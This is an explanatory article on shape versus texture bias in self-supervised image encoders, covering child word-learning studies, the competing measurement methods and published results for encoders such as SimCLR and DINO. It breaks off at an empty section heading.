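# Shape bias in self-supervised image encoders, and what it means for language learners built on them

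## What is shape bias, and what is a self-supervised image encoder?

Shape bias is the tendency to group objects by shape when another property, such as colour or texture, suggests a different grouping. Psychologists first described it in young children, who tend to extend a new noun to other objects of the same shape. Computer-vision researchers have since looked for it in neural networks, particularly image encoders, which turn an image into a list of numbers for other systems to use. A self-supervised encoder learns to do this from images alone, without human labels or captions. Some systems built on these encoders learn words, so the properties an encoder uses to group images can affect which objects a system applies a word to.

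### How children extend a new noun

The standard experiment dates from 1988, when the psychologists Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones showed people a small object and gave it a made-up name. Scientific American's *For Word Learning, Size Matters If You’re A Dog* describes a session with a three-year-old. The researcher showed the child a blue, wooden, U-shaped object about two inches square and said "This is a dax." Of the seven objects that followed, some had the same U shape but a different size, some had the same size but were made of cloth or sponge, and the rest had the same size and texture but a different shape. The researcher either held up one object and asked whether it was a dax, or held up two and asked which was.

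Landau and her colleagues tested two-year-olds, three-year-olds and adults. All three groups extended the name to objects that differed from the dax only in size or texture, and tended not to extend it to objects of a different shape. The largest object was four times as wide as the original. Van der Zee, Zulch and Mills (2012) point out in *Word Generalization by a Dog (Canis familiaris)* that using unfamiliar objects and names kept earlier learning from determining the answers.

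The first study had a sample of only 12, according to Kenderla, Kim and Kibbe (2023) in *Competition Between Object Topology and Surface Features*. In *Reproducibility and a unifying explanation*, a review co-written by Linda Smith, Kucker, Samuelson and colleagues acknowledge that the early samples and statistical tests fall short of present standards, but they regard the effect as robust after thirty years of further work. A later meta-analysis of 71 studies, *Examining the robustness and generalizability of the shape bias*, also supports the overall effect. However, journals seem to have favoured positive results, so the true effect may be smaller than the published one. Results also differ greatly from study to study, and about 95% of the variation reflects real differences between studies rather than sampling chance. Most of the children spoke English.

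In a recent version of the test, Bakopoulou, Lorenz and colleagues, in *Vocabulary and automatic attention*, let children aged 17 to 31 months handle three novel objects, then held one up, named it ("This is my zup") and asked for the child's own zup. One of the two remaining objects matched it in shape, the other in material. Children who could say more nouns chose the shape match more often, and those who could say more than 93 nouns chose it on 72% of trials.

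A preference for shape would help children learn count nouns, the kind that take "a" and a plural, such as "cup" or "chair". In English these mostly name solid things that resemble one another in shape but vary freely in colour and size. A child who hears "cup" once, of a red cup, and guesses that the word goes with the shape will be right about most other cups. Kenderla and colleagues note that shape is also a steadier guide, because a rigid object keeps its shape while its surface appearance changes with the light. The same guess would fail for other kinds of word, and children do not apply it to every word. By the age of three they extend a new adjective by colour or texture, according to the summary of Landau's experiments in Soja, Carey and Spelke (1992), *Perception, ontology, and word meaning*. When English-speaking children hear a mass noun ("some dax") used for a substance such as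 sand, they shift toward extending it by material.

A learner can know many object names and still extend new ones by a property other than shape. Van der Zee and colleagues ran a version of the dax test on Gable, a Border Collie who correctly fetched 43 of 54 toys by name. After ten minutes' practice with a new name, Gable chose an object of the original size in all ten trials and showed no preference for the original shape. After 39 days with the name, the dog tended to choose by texture. These results come from one dog, so they can't be generalized to the species.

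Researchers disagree about where children's preference for shape comes from. Kucker and colleagues hold that children learn it from words, because their early nouns mostly name solid things with characteristic shapes, and in time naming alone draws their attention to shape. They cite evidence that a child's vocabulary predicts the preference better than age does, and that teaching the preference early speeds up noun learning outside the laboratory. Diesendruck and Bloom (2003), in *How specific is the shape bias*, found that two- and three-year-olds also chose by shape when asked for an object of the same kind, with no new name involved. They concluded that the preference comes from beliefs about kinds of objects.

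The dispute matters for networks trained without labels. If children learn the preference from words, a network trained without words can't learn it the same way. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (Tartaglini, Vong and Lake, 2022) raises this point about a network trained on video from a camera worn on one child's head between the ages of 6 and 32 months. The footage covers the period in which English-speaking children acquire the bias, but the network received only the images.

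### Four cues in one mug

A blue mug with a fine speckle offers at least four visual cues to what it is: colour, texture, local shape and global shape. Texture is the repeating surface pattern, here the speckle, which is still recognisable in a fingernail-sized patch. Local shape consists of the edges, corners and parts that fit within a small region of the image, such as the curve of the rim or the place where the handle meets the wall. Global shape, which some researchers call configural shape, is the outline of the whole and the arrangement of the parts, here an upright cylinder with a loop at one side.

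Simple changes to a photograph can separate these cues. Cutting the photograph into tiles and shuffling them preserves the colour, the speckle and much of the local shape, but destroys the global shape. A line drawing of the mug keeps both local and global shape but removes colour and texture. "Texture" also has a slightly different meaning in the two fields. In the dax experiment it meant what the object was made of, cloth or sponge or wood, which a child can feel as well as see, but for an image encoder it can only be a pattern of pixels.

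Shape includes at least two cues, local parts and overall three-dimensional form, and experiments with children do not always separate them. Kucker and colleagues report that around their first birthday, children rely heavily on distinctive parts, such as a duck's bill or a car's wheels. The ability to abstract the overall form arrives nearer the age of two. The standard naming test does not measure that ability very well. Yee, Jones and Smith (2012) explain in *Changes in Visual Object Recognition Precede the Shape Bias* that the test's objects are simple, the correct choice matches the original's shape exactly, and the wrong choices share no parts with it. A child can therefore pass without working out how the parts fit together. A shape preference on this test shows that the child puts shape ahead of texture or size, but not how much of the shape the child takes in.

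"Same shape" can mean more than one thing. A mug and a doughnut have the same topology because each has exactly one hole, so either could in principle be stretched into the other, but their outlines are different. When Kenderla and colleagues had children choose between an object with the same outline and one with the same topology, the children showed no simple preference for either.

### From an image to an embedding

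An image encoder takes in the pixel values of an image and puts out a fixed number of values, 768 in one common design. This list is the image's embedding. One can treat it as an arrow in a space with 768 dimensions, and the useful fact about the space is that images the encoder treats as similar have arrows pointing in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how similar. For two embeddings *a* and *b*,

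cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

where the top line multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and the bottom line divides out the lengths of the arrows. The result is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed.

This lets researchers test a network on a version of the dax question. Tartaglini and colleagues gave each network three images, one standing for the dax, one sharing only its shape and one sharing only its texture. They took the network's choice to be whichever of the last two had the higher cosine similarity to the first. Other measures of distance gave very similar results. A network's "preference" means only which cue decides the comparison.

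An encoder learns by adjusting its weights, the internal numbers that determine its output. After training, developers often freeze the encoder, leaving its weights fixed while another system learns from its embeddings. A frozen encoder always gives the same embedding for the same image, regardless of what the other system learns or gets wrong.

Training without labels needs a task that the images themselves can supply, and three families of method are in wide use.

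- Contrastive methods, such as SimCLR and MoCo, make two randomly altered copies of each image, for instance by cropping it and shifting its colours. They train the encoder to give the two copies similar embeddings and to give different images dissimilar ones.
- Self-distillation methods, the DINO series up to DINOv3, train one copy of the network (the student) to match the output of a second copy (the teacher) on different crops of the same image. The teacher's weights are a slow running average of the student's, and the original method needs no comparison with other images.
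- Masked-image modelling, as in the masked autoencoder or MAE, hides most of an image and trains the network to fill in the missing pixels from the patches that remain.

None of these tasks is defined in terms of objects, names or kinds. The similarities an encoder learns are a by-product of the task and the training images.

### Decodable, preferred and used

Saying that an encoder "represents shape" can mean any of three things. Shape may be decodable, meaning that a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on the embeddings) can recover it. It may be preferred, meaning that it determines the answer when shape and texture conflict. Or it may be used, meaning that it contributes to the encoder's results on ordinary images, where the cues mostly agree.

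An invented encoder with only two numbers in its embedding is enough to show the difference between the first claim and the second. The first number represents shape, 1 for a mug and −1 for a bowl, and the second represents texture, 3 for speckled and −3 for plain. The reference object is a speckled mug.

| Object | Embedding | Cosine similarity to the speckled mug |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speckled mug | (1, 3) | 1.0 |
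| Plain mug | (1, −3) | −0.8 |
| Speckled bowl | (−1, 3) | 0.8 |

The speckled bowl comes out much closer than the plain mug, and the texture match is closer whichever of the four possible objects is the reference. This encoder would score 0% for shape on a test that pits shape against texture, yet a linear probe could read the shape from the first number without error. If the two scales were swapped, with 3 for shape and 1 for texture, the shape score would rise to 100% and the probe's result would not change. Shape can therefore be perfectly decodable whatever the encoder's preference, because a probe can give more weight to a weak signal and plain cosine similarity cannot.

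Which cue an encoder uses is harder to establish than either of these. Suppose that in a certain café every mug is speckled and every bowl is plain. The invented encoder separates mugs from bowls perfectly, but we can't tell from this which cue was responsible. For two speckled mugs, the top line of the cosine formula comes to 10, of which 9 comes from texture. But if the café switched to crockery with a faint speckle, halfway between speckled and plain, the texture number would be zero for every item, and the encoder would still sort mugs from bowls correctly by shape alone. An encoder can follow texture every time it conflicts with shape and still sort objects perfectly well by shape when no other cue competes. A relative measure (which cue wins) and an absolute one (how well the encoder does with a single cue) can therefore give different impressions of the same network. Finding out what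 an encoder uses on real photographs means altering one cue at a time and measuring how far its performance falls.

All of this affects a word learner built on a frozen encoder. The simplest kind, a prototype learner, stores the average embedding of the examples it has had for a word and extends the word to whatever lies nearest that average. Give it the invented encoder and one speckled mug called "dax", and in a forced choice it will apply "dax" to the speckled bowl rather than the plain mug. This choice comes from the relative sizes of the shape and texture values in the embedding, since nothing in the learner itself favours texture. Give it a speckled mug and a plain mug, both called "dax", and the texture values cancel, so the average becomes (1, 0) and the learner extends the word by shape. A learner can therefore overcome the encoder's preference if the embedding contains shape information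 and the examples share a shape but vary in texture, though a child in the dax experiment had only one example.

The child also heard the word. In the study by Bakopoulou and colleagues, children looked equally at the shape match and the material match before the experimenter spoke, and only afterwards looked more at the object they went on to choose. A frozen encoder cannot respond to a name, so its embedding of the mug is the same whether the question is "which one is also a dax?" or "which one is also blue?" Any shift toward shape that a noun causes must happen in the part of the system that is still learning, which can only use what the embedding contains.

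## How is a preference for shape measured, and can the score be trusted?

The standard measure of shape bias in neural networks uses one set of 1,280 images. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) created the set in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* to settle a disagreement about how convolutional neural networks (CNNs), then the usual design for recognising objects, do so. Many researchers thought that these networks recognise a car by combining edges into parts such as wheels and windows, then combining the parts into a car. Others had found that the networks still classified pictures well after their layout was scrambled, so texture alone might be enough.

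### The cue-conflict test

Geirhos and colleagues began with images that lacked one cue. People recognised black silhouettes and edge drawings much better than the networks did. This was hard to interpret, because the networks had trained only on photographs and might have failed on any unfamiliar kind of picture. The researchers therefore wanted images that looked roughly natural but contained two contradictory cues.

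1. They collected 160 photographs of single objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 classes (among them cat, elephant, car, bottle and clock), and 48 texture images, three per class. An animal's texture image is a patch of its skin or fur. Bottles have no typical surface, so their texture images show many bottles side by side. The researchers kept only images that all four networks in the study classified correctly.
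2. They merged an object photograph with a texture image by style transfer, an algorithm that uses a trained network to describe both. From the object photograph it takes the network's responses at each location. From the texture image it takes only which responses tend to occur together, wherever they are. It then adjusts a new image until it matches both descriptions. The result might be the outline of a cat covered in elephant skin.
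3. They made five images for each pairing of a shape class with a texture class, which gives 16 × 16 × 5 = 1,280. In 80 of these both cues come from the same class, such as a bicycle filled with bicycles, and the score leaves those out.
4. Ten people saw each image for 200 milliseconds, then a patch of noise, and had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The instructions asked which object they saw and did not favour shape or texture. The networks received the same images. They had learned to sort photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large labelled collection, so the researchers grouped the relevant classes under the 16 and ignored the rest.
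5. They counted the answers. For the cat in elephant skin, "cat" is a shape choice, "elephant" is a texture choice, and any other answer drops out.

The score is then

shape bias = shape choices / (shape choices + texture choices)

People scored 95.9%. AlexNet scored 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%. All four are supervised networks designed between 2012 and 2015, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest. Geirhos and colleagues also retrained ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet in which each photograph was redrawn in the style of a randomly chosen painting. Its score rose from 22% to 81%, so the preference for texture came from the training images, not the design of the network.

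Two control experiments supported the result for people. Ten other people who were told to ignore shape and answer by texture still showed a substantial shape bias. The researchers also made conflict images without style transfer, by cutting a texture photograph to the outline of an object from another class. People again favoured shape, but the networks' preference for texture was weaker.

### The triplet test

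The cue-conflict test requires a network that outputs class labels, but a self-supervised encoder outputs embeddings. Researchers can train a linear probe to predict classes from those embeddings, but the score then describes the encoder and the probe together.

Even when a network has its own classifier, its final choices only partly reflect what the layer before the output represents. Oliveira, Marques and Oliveira (2023), in *Connecting metrics for shape-texture knowledge in computer vision*, computed the cue-conflict score for 624 networks trained on ImageNet. They also estimated how many units in that layer represent shape and how many represent texture, by checking how closely the units' responses agreed across pairs of images that shared only their shape or only their texture. The two measures correlated at *r* = 0.66, which they call strong, but one measure accounts for only about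 44% of the variation in the other.

The triplet test is the three-image version of the dax question and compares embeddings directly. Tartaglini and colleagues took the embeddings from the layer before the classifier. They used each of the 1,200 conflict images as the reference in turn and drew 28 random pairs of matches for it, which gave 33,600 triplets. A shape match had to come from the same original photograph as the reference, so images of two different cats did not count as a shape match. Every trial produces a choice, so the score is the number of shape choices divided by the number of trials, and chance is 50%.

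Under this strict rule, the reference and its shape match have the same outline in the same place, so a program that merely compared pixels could often find the match. An untrained ResNet-50 did indeed favour shape. Tartaglini and colleagues therefore moved the objects to random positions and built 256 new images from 16 unfamiliar shapes and 16 textures. Each image has 15 possible shape matches and 15 texture matches, giving 256 × 15 × 15 = 57,600 triplets. With the unfamiliar objects in random positions, the untrained network scored about 50%. A triplet score is therefore hard to interpret without the score of an untrained network of the same design.

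Because the test forces a choice, it also counts near ties as decisions. A similarity of 0.71 for the shape match and 0.70 for the texture match counts as much toward the score as 0.95 and 0.10.

The two tests can give quite different numbers for the same network. On the original conflict images, ResNet-50 scores about 20% for shape on the classification test and 2% on the triplet test. Tartaglini and colleagues found this surprising and did not explain it. The trained classifier may give shape more weight than plain cosine similarity does.

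### Objections to the conflict images

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue that the cue-conflict images biased networks towards texture and the answer screen biased people towards shape.

Style transfer carries over colour and pieces of contour as well as texture. The bottle images show most clearly why shape and texture are hard to separate. Geirhos and colleagues themselves remark that a single bottle is a shape and becomes a texture only when there are many. A network that answers "bottle" to a car covered in small bottles may have recognised one of them by its shape.

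Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found evidence of the same mixing. They compared networks' accuracy on each class in the conflict images with their accuracy on plain silhouettes and edge drawings. Accuracy at identifying the shape in the conflict images correlated mainly with accuracy on edge drawings, not silhouettes. Accuracy at identifying the texture also correlated with accuracy on the shape drawings. A "shape choice" on this test may therefore depend mostly on local contours, so the score is weak evidence that a network uses global shape.

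In the test images, the texture also covers the background. Burgert and colleagues note that convolutional networks add up evidence from all over an image, so a texture that fills the frame outweighs an outline that occupies part of it. When Tartaglini and colleagues faded the background to white in steps, the shape score rose in every network they tried. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), Doshi, Fel and colleagues report consistent increases across 86 networks when they masked the background. They argue that a true measure of shape representation should barely change when only the background does. On their account, a high score may mean that a network uses shape well or only that something has weakened the texture. They devised a separate Configural Shape Score to measure sensitivity to the arrangement of parts.

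The objection to the human results is that people answered by choosing from 16 icons, which were simple silhouettes of the classes. Someone who noticed both the cat shape and the elephant skin might have clicked on the cat because its icon looked like what they had just seen. Tartaglini and colleagues also raised this possibility. Burgert and colleagues used printed class names instead, but their experiment had no conflict images, so it can't show how much the icons mattered.

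People may also have chosen shape because they could not recognize the texture. Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both classes in each conflict image. They named the shape correctly 78% of the time and the texture 42% of the time. Agreement between people, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture. Difficulty naming the texture may also explain why people kept choosing shape when told to go by texture, which Geirhos and colleagues attributed to shape being hard to ignore.

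I would not conclude from these objections that people and the older networks behave alike.

People still answered by shape when they saw the same texture-filled backgrounds, and also when the texture stopped at the object's outline. But the size of the gap, 95.9% against 22.1%, depends heavily on how the researchers built the images and the answer screen.

### What the ratio leaves out

The formula ignores images on which a network names neither the shape class nor the texture class, and better images would not fix this. Kim and colleagues imagine a weak network that names the shape class on 8% of images and the texture class on 2%, and a strong network that names them on 80% and 20%. Over 1,200 images, the weak network makes 96 shape choices and 24 texture choices, while the strong network makes 960 and 240. Both score 0.8, because 96 / (96 + 24) = 960 / (960 + 240), even though the weak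 network matched neither cue on 1,080 images and the strong network always matched one.

Answers that match neither cue are common. Kim and colleagues tested convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. When the networks could choose among all their labels, their top answer was, on average, the shape class for 4% of the conflict images and the texture class for 21%, so three quarters of the answers would drop out of the score. With a restricted set of labels, the figures rose to 20% and 30%, and half the answers would still drop out.

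Restricting the labels can also change which answer the test records. Suppose a network's most likely label for a cat-shaped image is "rabbit" and its next is "cat". Rabbit is not among the 16 classes, so the test records "cat" and counts it as a shape match. The averages above suggest a large effect, with a score of 0.16 with all labels and 0.40 with a restricted set, but most of the individual networks that Kim and colleagues list change much less. ResNet-50 rises from just under 0.20 to 0.22 and VGG-16 from 0.10 to 0.11, while InceptionV3 falls from 0.56 to 0.50.

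Blurring the test images can also change a network's shape score, even though the network stays the same. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) blurred the images before giving them to OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, a large encoder trained on images with captions. Its score was 0.60 on the sharp images and rose steadily with more blur, which removes fine texture. They argue that a moderate blur makes the comparison with people fairer, because human vision also loses fine detail when an image appears for only 200 milliseconds. However, as the blur increased, the overlap between the network's mistakes and people's mistakes grew only up to a point and then shrank, so a network with a higher shape score is not necessarily more like a person.

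Papers also differ in how they average. Wolff and colleagues pool all the images that count, whereas *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) takes the median of the per-class scores. The median gives a class with three usable answers the same weight as a class with fifty, so small differences in scores between papers may mean nothing.

### Suppressing one cue at a time

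Burgert and colleagues do without conflict altogether. They weaken one cue in an ordinary photograph and measure how much recognition suffers:

relative accuracy = accuracy on the altered photographs / accuracy on the originals

A value of 1 means that weakening the cue made no difference. This is closer to measuring which cues a network uses than which one it prefers.

They took 50 photographs for each of 16 classes. To suppress global shape, they cut each photograph into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the tiles. To suppress local shape, they used a 6 × 6 grid, whose tiles are about 37 pixels wide. They reduced texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths small variations but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting to greyscale. Twenty people each saw one version of every photograph and chose a class name or "not clear". A network was counted as correct only if it gave the right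 class a probability above 0.5.

| Relative accuracy | Global shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Texture suppressed | Greyscale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| EfficientNet | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| ViT, trained on labels | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
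| CLIP ViT | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

The basic ResNet-50 kept only 28% of its accuracy when small tiles were shuffled, compared with 80% after the filter. Shuffling preserves the texture within each tile, so it should have done little harm if the network relied mainly on texture. Burgert and colleagues conclude that the network relies on local shape, and that the cue-conflict test may have mistaken this for a reliance on texture. A longer training schedule with stronger augmentation raised the share of accuracy the same design kept after shuffling from 28% to 62%. Modern training does not always help, though, since EfficientNet kept only 24%.

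CLIP, which learned to match images with captions, came closest to people. Burgert and colleagues suggest that captions steer an encoder towards meaning and away from surface detail. The main table includes no purely self-supervised encoder, so it can't separate the effect of captions from that of training without class labels. The nearest case is ConvNeXtV2, which trained first with masked-image modelling and then on labels. It kept 65% of its accuracy under local shape suppression.

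Suppressing local shape also did more harm than suppressing texture in 88% of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The classes that depended least on local shape included zebra, guacamole and stone wall. When two cues were suppressed at once in ordinary photographs, a ResNet-50 did best with only shape remaining, worse with only texture, and almost failed with only colour. Networks trained on medical images instead depended more on colour, and those trained on aerial and satellite images depended more on texture.

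The alterations differ in strength, which makes comparisons between cues less reliable. In the researchers' own measurements, where an untouched photograph scores 1, the bilateral filter left 0.52 of the texture and the 6 × 6 shuffle left only 0.18 of the shape. A network could depend on texture a good deal and still lose little from the filter. Comparing people with networks on the same alteration avoids this problem.

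Shuffling also leaves visible lines where the tiles meet. To check their effect, Burgert and colleagues drew the lines from a shuffled image onto the intact photograph. With an 8 × 8 grid, the basic ResNet-50 scored 0.54 with the lines alone and 0.07 with shuffled tiles, so the lines account for about half of the loss in this case. In another check, replacing the 0.5 threshold with the network's most likely class raised the basic ResNet-50's result for local shape from 0.28 to 0.36 but did not change the order of the cues.

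Burgert and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. Shape, texture and colour overlap, and altering an image to suppress one of these cues reduces it without eliminating it. Some networks may also have an advantage because their training included similar alterations, such as blanking out parts of the image. The experiment with people showed images only briefly and used only 16 classes.

### Separate images for shape and texture

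Kim and colleagues put the two cues in separate images in their benchmark, REFINED-BIAS. They chose ten classes that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglass and iPod, and ten that people recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberry and cheetah. They collected 300 photographs of each class, 6,000 in total. For a shape image, they isolated the object, blurred its interior and drew its contours in white on black. For a texture image, they cut patches of four sizes from inside the object and rearranged them so that no outline remained. People named 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures correctly, a much smaller gap than on the conflict images.

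The score uses the rank of the correct label among all the network's labels, where rank 1 is the most likely. For *N* images,

shape sensitivity = (1/*N*) × Σ 1/*r*(shape, *i*)

texture sensitivity = (1/*N*) × Σ 1/*r*(texture, *i*)

where *r*(shape, *i*) is the rank of the correct class for shape image *i*, and *r*(texture, *i*) is the same for texture image *i*. This average is known as the mean reciprocal rank. If the correct labels for three shape images come 1st, 2nd and 100th, the sensitivity is (1 + 0.5 + 0.01) / 3 ≈ 0.50. Plain accuracy would be 0.33 and would treat 2nd place and 100th place alike. Kim and colleagues then define

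shape preference = shape sensitivity / (shape sensitivity + texture sensitivity)

and report it alongside the two sensitivities, so that a reader can distinguish a weak network from a strong one with the same ratio.

An ordinary ResNet-50 has a shape sensitivity of 0.56 and a texture sensitivity of 0.57, which gives a shape preference of 0.50. The same design scored 0.22 on the cue-conflict test and 0.02 on triplets. Adversarial training, in which a network learns from images with tiny changes chosen to mislead it, shows why the sensitivities are useful to measure. One ResNet-50 with strong adversarial training scored about 0.74 on the cue-conflict test, more than three times the ordinary network's score. But on the separate images it was less sensitive than the ordinary network to both shape (0.43) and texture (0.50).

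However, a "preference" computed this way no longer involves a conflict between shape and texture. A classifier trained on the invented encoder for mugs and bowls could name every shape and every texture, so its shape preference by this formula would be 0.50, even though texture wins every conflict. The ratio is better understood as a comparison of two abilities, although Kim and colleagues maintain that it still measures preference, and more precisely than before.

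The evidence that the REFINED-BIAS benchmark works also has a weakness. The REFINED-BIAS paper lists training methods that should increase shape preference, and counts it in the benchmark's favour that it shows those increases. It faults the triplet test and Burgert and colleagues' suppression method for each missing some of them. One of the expected increases was for contrastive learning, and REFINED-BIAS did show it. But whether contrastive learning increases shape preference is the question in dispute for self-supervised encoders, so agreement with the expectation can't also serve as proof that the benchmark is right.

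The results also depend on the choice of classes. When Kim and colleagues included classes without a distinctive shape or texture, their preference measure gave mixed results, and most of the expected differences were no longer statistically significant. They also say that their contour images may miss three-dimensional form and changes of viewpoint, that traces of shape may remain in the texture images, and that the benchmark needs more classes. Because the benchmark relies on labels, a self-supervised encoder again needs a linear probe before it can be tested.

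### Choosing a test for a frozen encoder

The right test depends on what the learner does with the embeddings. A prototype learner compares them unchanged, as the triplet test does. A learner that trains new layers on top of them resembles a linear probe, so the sensitivities in REFINED-BIAS may be a better guide to what it could achieve.

| Test | Needs a classifier? | What it can show | What it cannot show |
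| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cue conflict, from Geirhos and colleagues | Yes | Which cue wins when a network must name a familiar class | How often the network recognises either cue; whether a shape choice came from the outline or from local contours |
| Triplets, from Tartaglini and colleagues | No | Which cue decides similarity in the embedding, including for unfamiliar objects | Whether the losing cue is still decodable; whether a win was narrow or wide |
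| Suppression, from Burgert and colleagues | Yes | How much accuracy on ordinary photographs falls when one cue weakens | Which cue would win a conflict; a fair ranking of cues when the alterations differ in strength |
| REFINED-BIAS, from Kim and colleagues | Yes | How well a network recognises each cue alone, among all its labels | Which cue would win when both are in the same image |

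## Do self-supervised encoders prefer texture to shape?

Most self-supervised encoders available in 2020 preferred texture to shape on the cue-conflict test. For later encoders, the answer depends on the encoder and the test, and no paper seems to report a score for DINOv3.

### The contrastive encoders of 2020

In *On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2020) used the cue-conflict images to test eight contrastive encoders and 24 networks trained on labels. The contrastive encoders were all versions of ResNet-50: InsDis, MoCo, MoCo v2, PIRL, InfoMin, and SimCLR in three widths. Each encoder's predictions came from a linear probe trained on ImageNet's classes.

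Most of the eight self-supervised encoders had the strong texture bias typical of supervised networks. SimCLR's bias was weaker. It made 58.3 to 61.2% texture choices, a shape bias of about 39 to 42%, similar to the supervised Inception-V3 at 60.7% texture choices. People made about 4% texture choices.

Two networks with the same score can still get different images wrong, so Geirhos and colleagues also measured how much their mistakes overlapped, on a scale where 0 is the overlap expected by chance. Two people typically scored 0.32. On the conflict images, edge drawings and silhouettes, a self-supervised and a supervised network shared as many mistakes as two supervised networks did, and both kinds shared far fewer with people. The researchers concluded that replacing labels with a contrastive task had changed the networks' strategy very little. However, some of the overlap may arise because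 all the networks learned from ImageNet photographs and gave their answers through a classifier trained on ImageNet's labels.

The study left open whether SimCLR's weaker texture bias came from its objective (the task it trains on) or from its augmentations, the random crops, colour changes and blurring it applies to each image. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, had a control for exactly this. They compared four self-supervised objectives with training on labels:

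- Rotation turns an image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and trains the network to tell which.
- Exemplar makes eight altered copies of an image and trains the network to place them closer to one another than to other images.
- BigBiGAN trains an encoder alongside a network that generates images.
- SimCLR is the contrastive method already described.

The control was a supervised ResNet-50 trained with SimCLR's augmentations. In every case the researchers froze the convolutional layers, retrained the layers above them on ImageNet's labels and ran the cue-conflict test. In the table, "shape match" is the share of conflict images that the network assigned to the shape class, and "texture match" is the share it assigned to the texture class. The remaining answers matched neither.

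| Network and training | Shape bias | Shape match | Texture match | ImageNet accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50, labels | 21.9% | 13.5% | 48.2% | 75.8% |
| ResNet-50, Rotation | 32.3% | 14.2% | 29.8% | 44.4% |
| ResNet-50, Exemplar | 14.4% | 7.5% | 44.7% | 41.8% |
| ResNet-50, BigBiGAN | 31.9% | 17.7% | 37.7% | 55.4% |
| ResNet-50, SimCLR | 37.0% | 17.3% | 29.4% | 69.2% |
| ResNet-50, labels with SimCLR's augmentations | 40.4% | 23.1% | 34.0% | 76.3% |
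| AlexNet, labels | 29.8% | 17.5% | 41.2% | 57.0% |
| AlexNet, Rotation | 47.0% | 21.6% | 24.3% | 44.8% |
| AlexNet, Exemplar | 29.9% | 12.6% | 29.5% | 37.2% |

Rotation, BigBiGAN and SimCLR lowered the texture bias in ResNet-50, while Exemplar raised it. Exemplar did not change the ratio in AlexNet. Neither network exceeded 50% shape with any objective.

The match columns show that some of these gains in shape bias came mostly from fewer texture matches. The Rotation ResNet-50 named the shape hardly more often than the label-trained one (14.2% against 13.5%). Its shape bias was ten points higher because it named the texture much less often, and its ImageNet accuracy of 44.4% suggests that it was worse at recognition in general. SimCLR gained nearly four points in shape matches but lost almost nineteen in texture matches, and more than half of its answers matched neither cue.

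The control, trained on labels with SimCLR's augmentations, did better than SimCLR on both cues and had the higher shape bias, 40.4% against 37.0%. SimCLR's objective therefore added nothing to the preference for shape beyond the effect of its augmentations, and Hermann and colleagues concluded that augmentation was the more important factor. The comparison covers only one contrastive method in one architecture, but it's the best controlled of the early results, and it suggests that whether an encoder is self-supervised is, on its own, a poor predictor of which cue it prefers.

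### The same encoders on different images

Tartaglini and colleagues tested encoders with triplets instead of a classifier, and one self-supervised encoder, a ResNet-50 trained with the self-distillation method DINO, behaved quite differently from the contrastive group. They also tested a supervised ResNet-50, a supervised vision transformer (ViT, which cuts an image into patches and combines information across them), CLIP, and the encoder trained on one child's head-camera video, SAYCam-S. For baselines, they averaged the results of ten untrained ResNet-50s and ten untrained ViTs.

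On the original conflict images, every network favoured texture except the DINO encoder and the untrained ResNet-50, which leaned slightly towards shape.

On a fully white background, where only a textured silhouette remained, DINO's shape score was nearly 100%. The transformers, CLIP among them, and SAYCam-S reached 70 to 80%, while the supervised ResNet-50 scored only slightly above half. When the silhouettes shrank to 20% of their original size, every network chose shape on at least 90% of triplets, compared with 60 to 100% at full size. This may be because a large object shows a bigger and more detailed patch of texture.

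These silhouettes made it easier for networks to score high on shape. On the cut-out images from the 2018 cue-conflict study, networks still leaned towards texture. Tartaglini and colleagues attribute the difference to what fills the outline. Filling it with a piece of a photograph from another class removes the object's inner features and may add recognisable parts of something else. Their own silhouettes came from style-transfer images, so inner contours of the original object could survive. A high score on them may therefore reflect local shape inside the outline as well as the outline itself.

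The last experiment used unfamiliar shapes and textures and came closest to the dax test. Shape scores were lower overall. With the objects aligned, every network still preferred shape at the smallest size. As the objects grew, most scores fell and some networks ended up preferring texture, but DINO's score rose. Tartaglini and colleagues left the reason for this as an open question.

The untrained ResNet-50 also favoured shape on the aligned silhouettes, so part of DINO's near-perfect score could come from matching positions, although DINO scored higher than the untrained network on every version of these images. The fairest test of what training added uses unfamiliar objects in random positions, where the untrained ResNet-50 was at chance. On that test, Tartaglini and colleagues single out the supervised ResNet-50, the supervised ViT and CLIP, all trained with labels or captions, as choosing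 shape more often than their untrained counterparts.

It is unclear whether SAYCam-S learned its apparent shape preference (70 to 80% on silhouettes), because it has a different architecture, ResNeXt-50, and the study had no untrained ResNeXt-50 to compare it with. A shape preference learned from a child's view of the world without any words would count against the idea that children need words to learn one. The researchers call the strong shape preference of the self-supervised networks "somewhat puzzling" from a developmental point of view.

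### Masked and contrastive training

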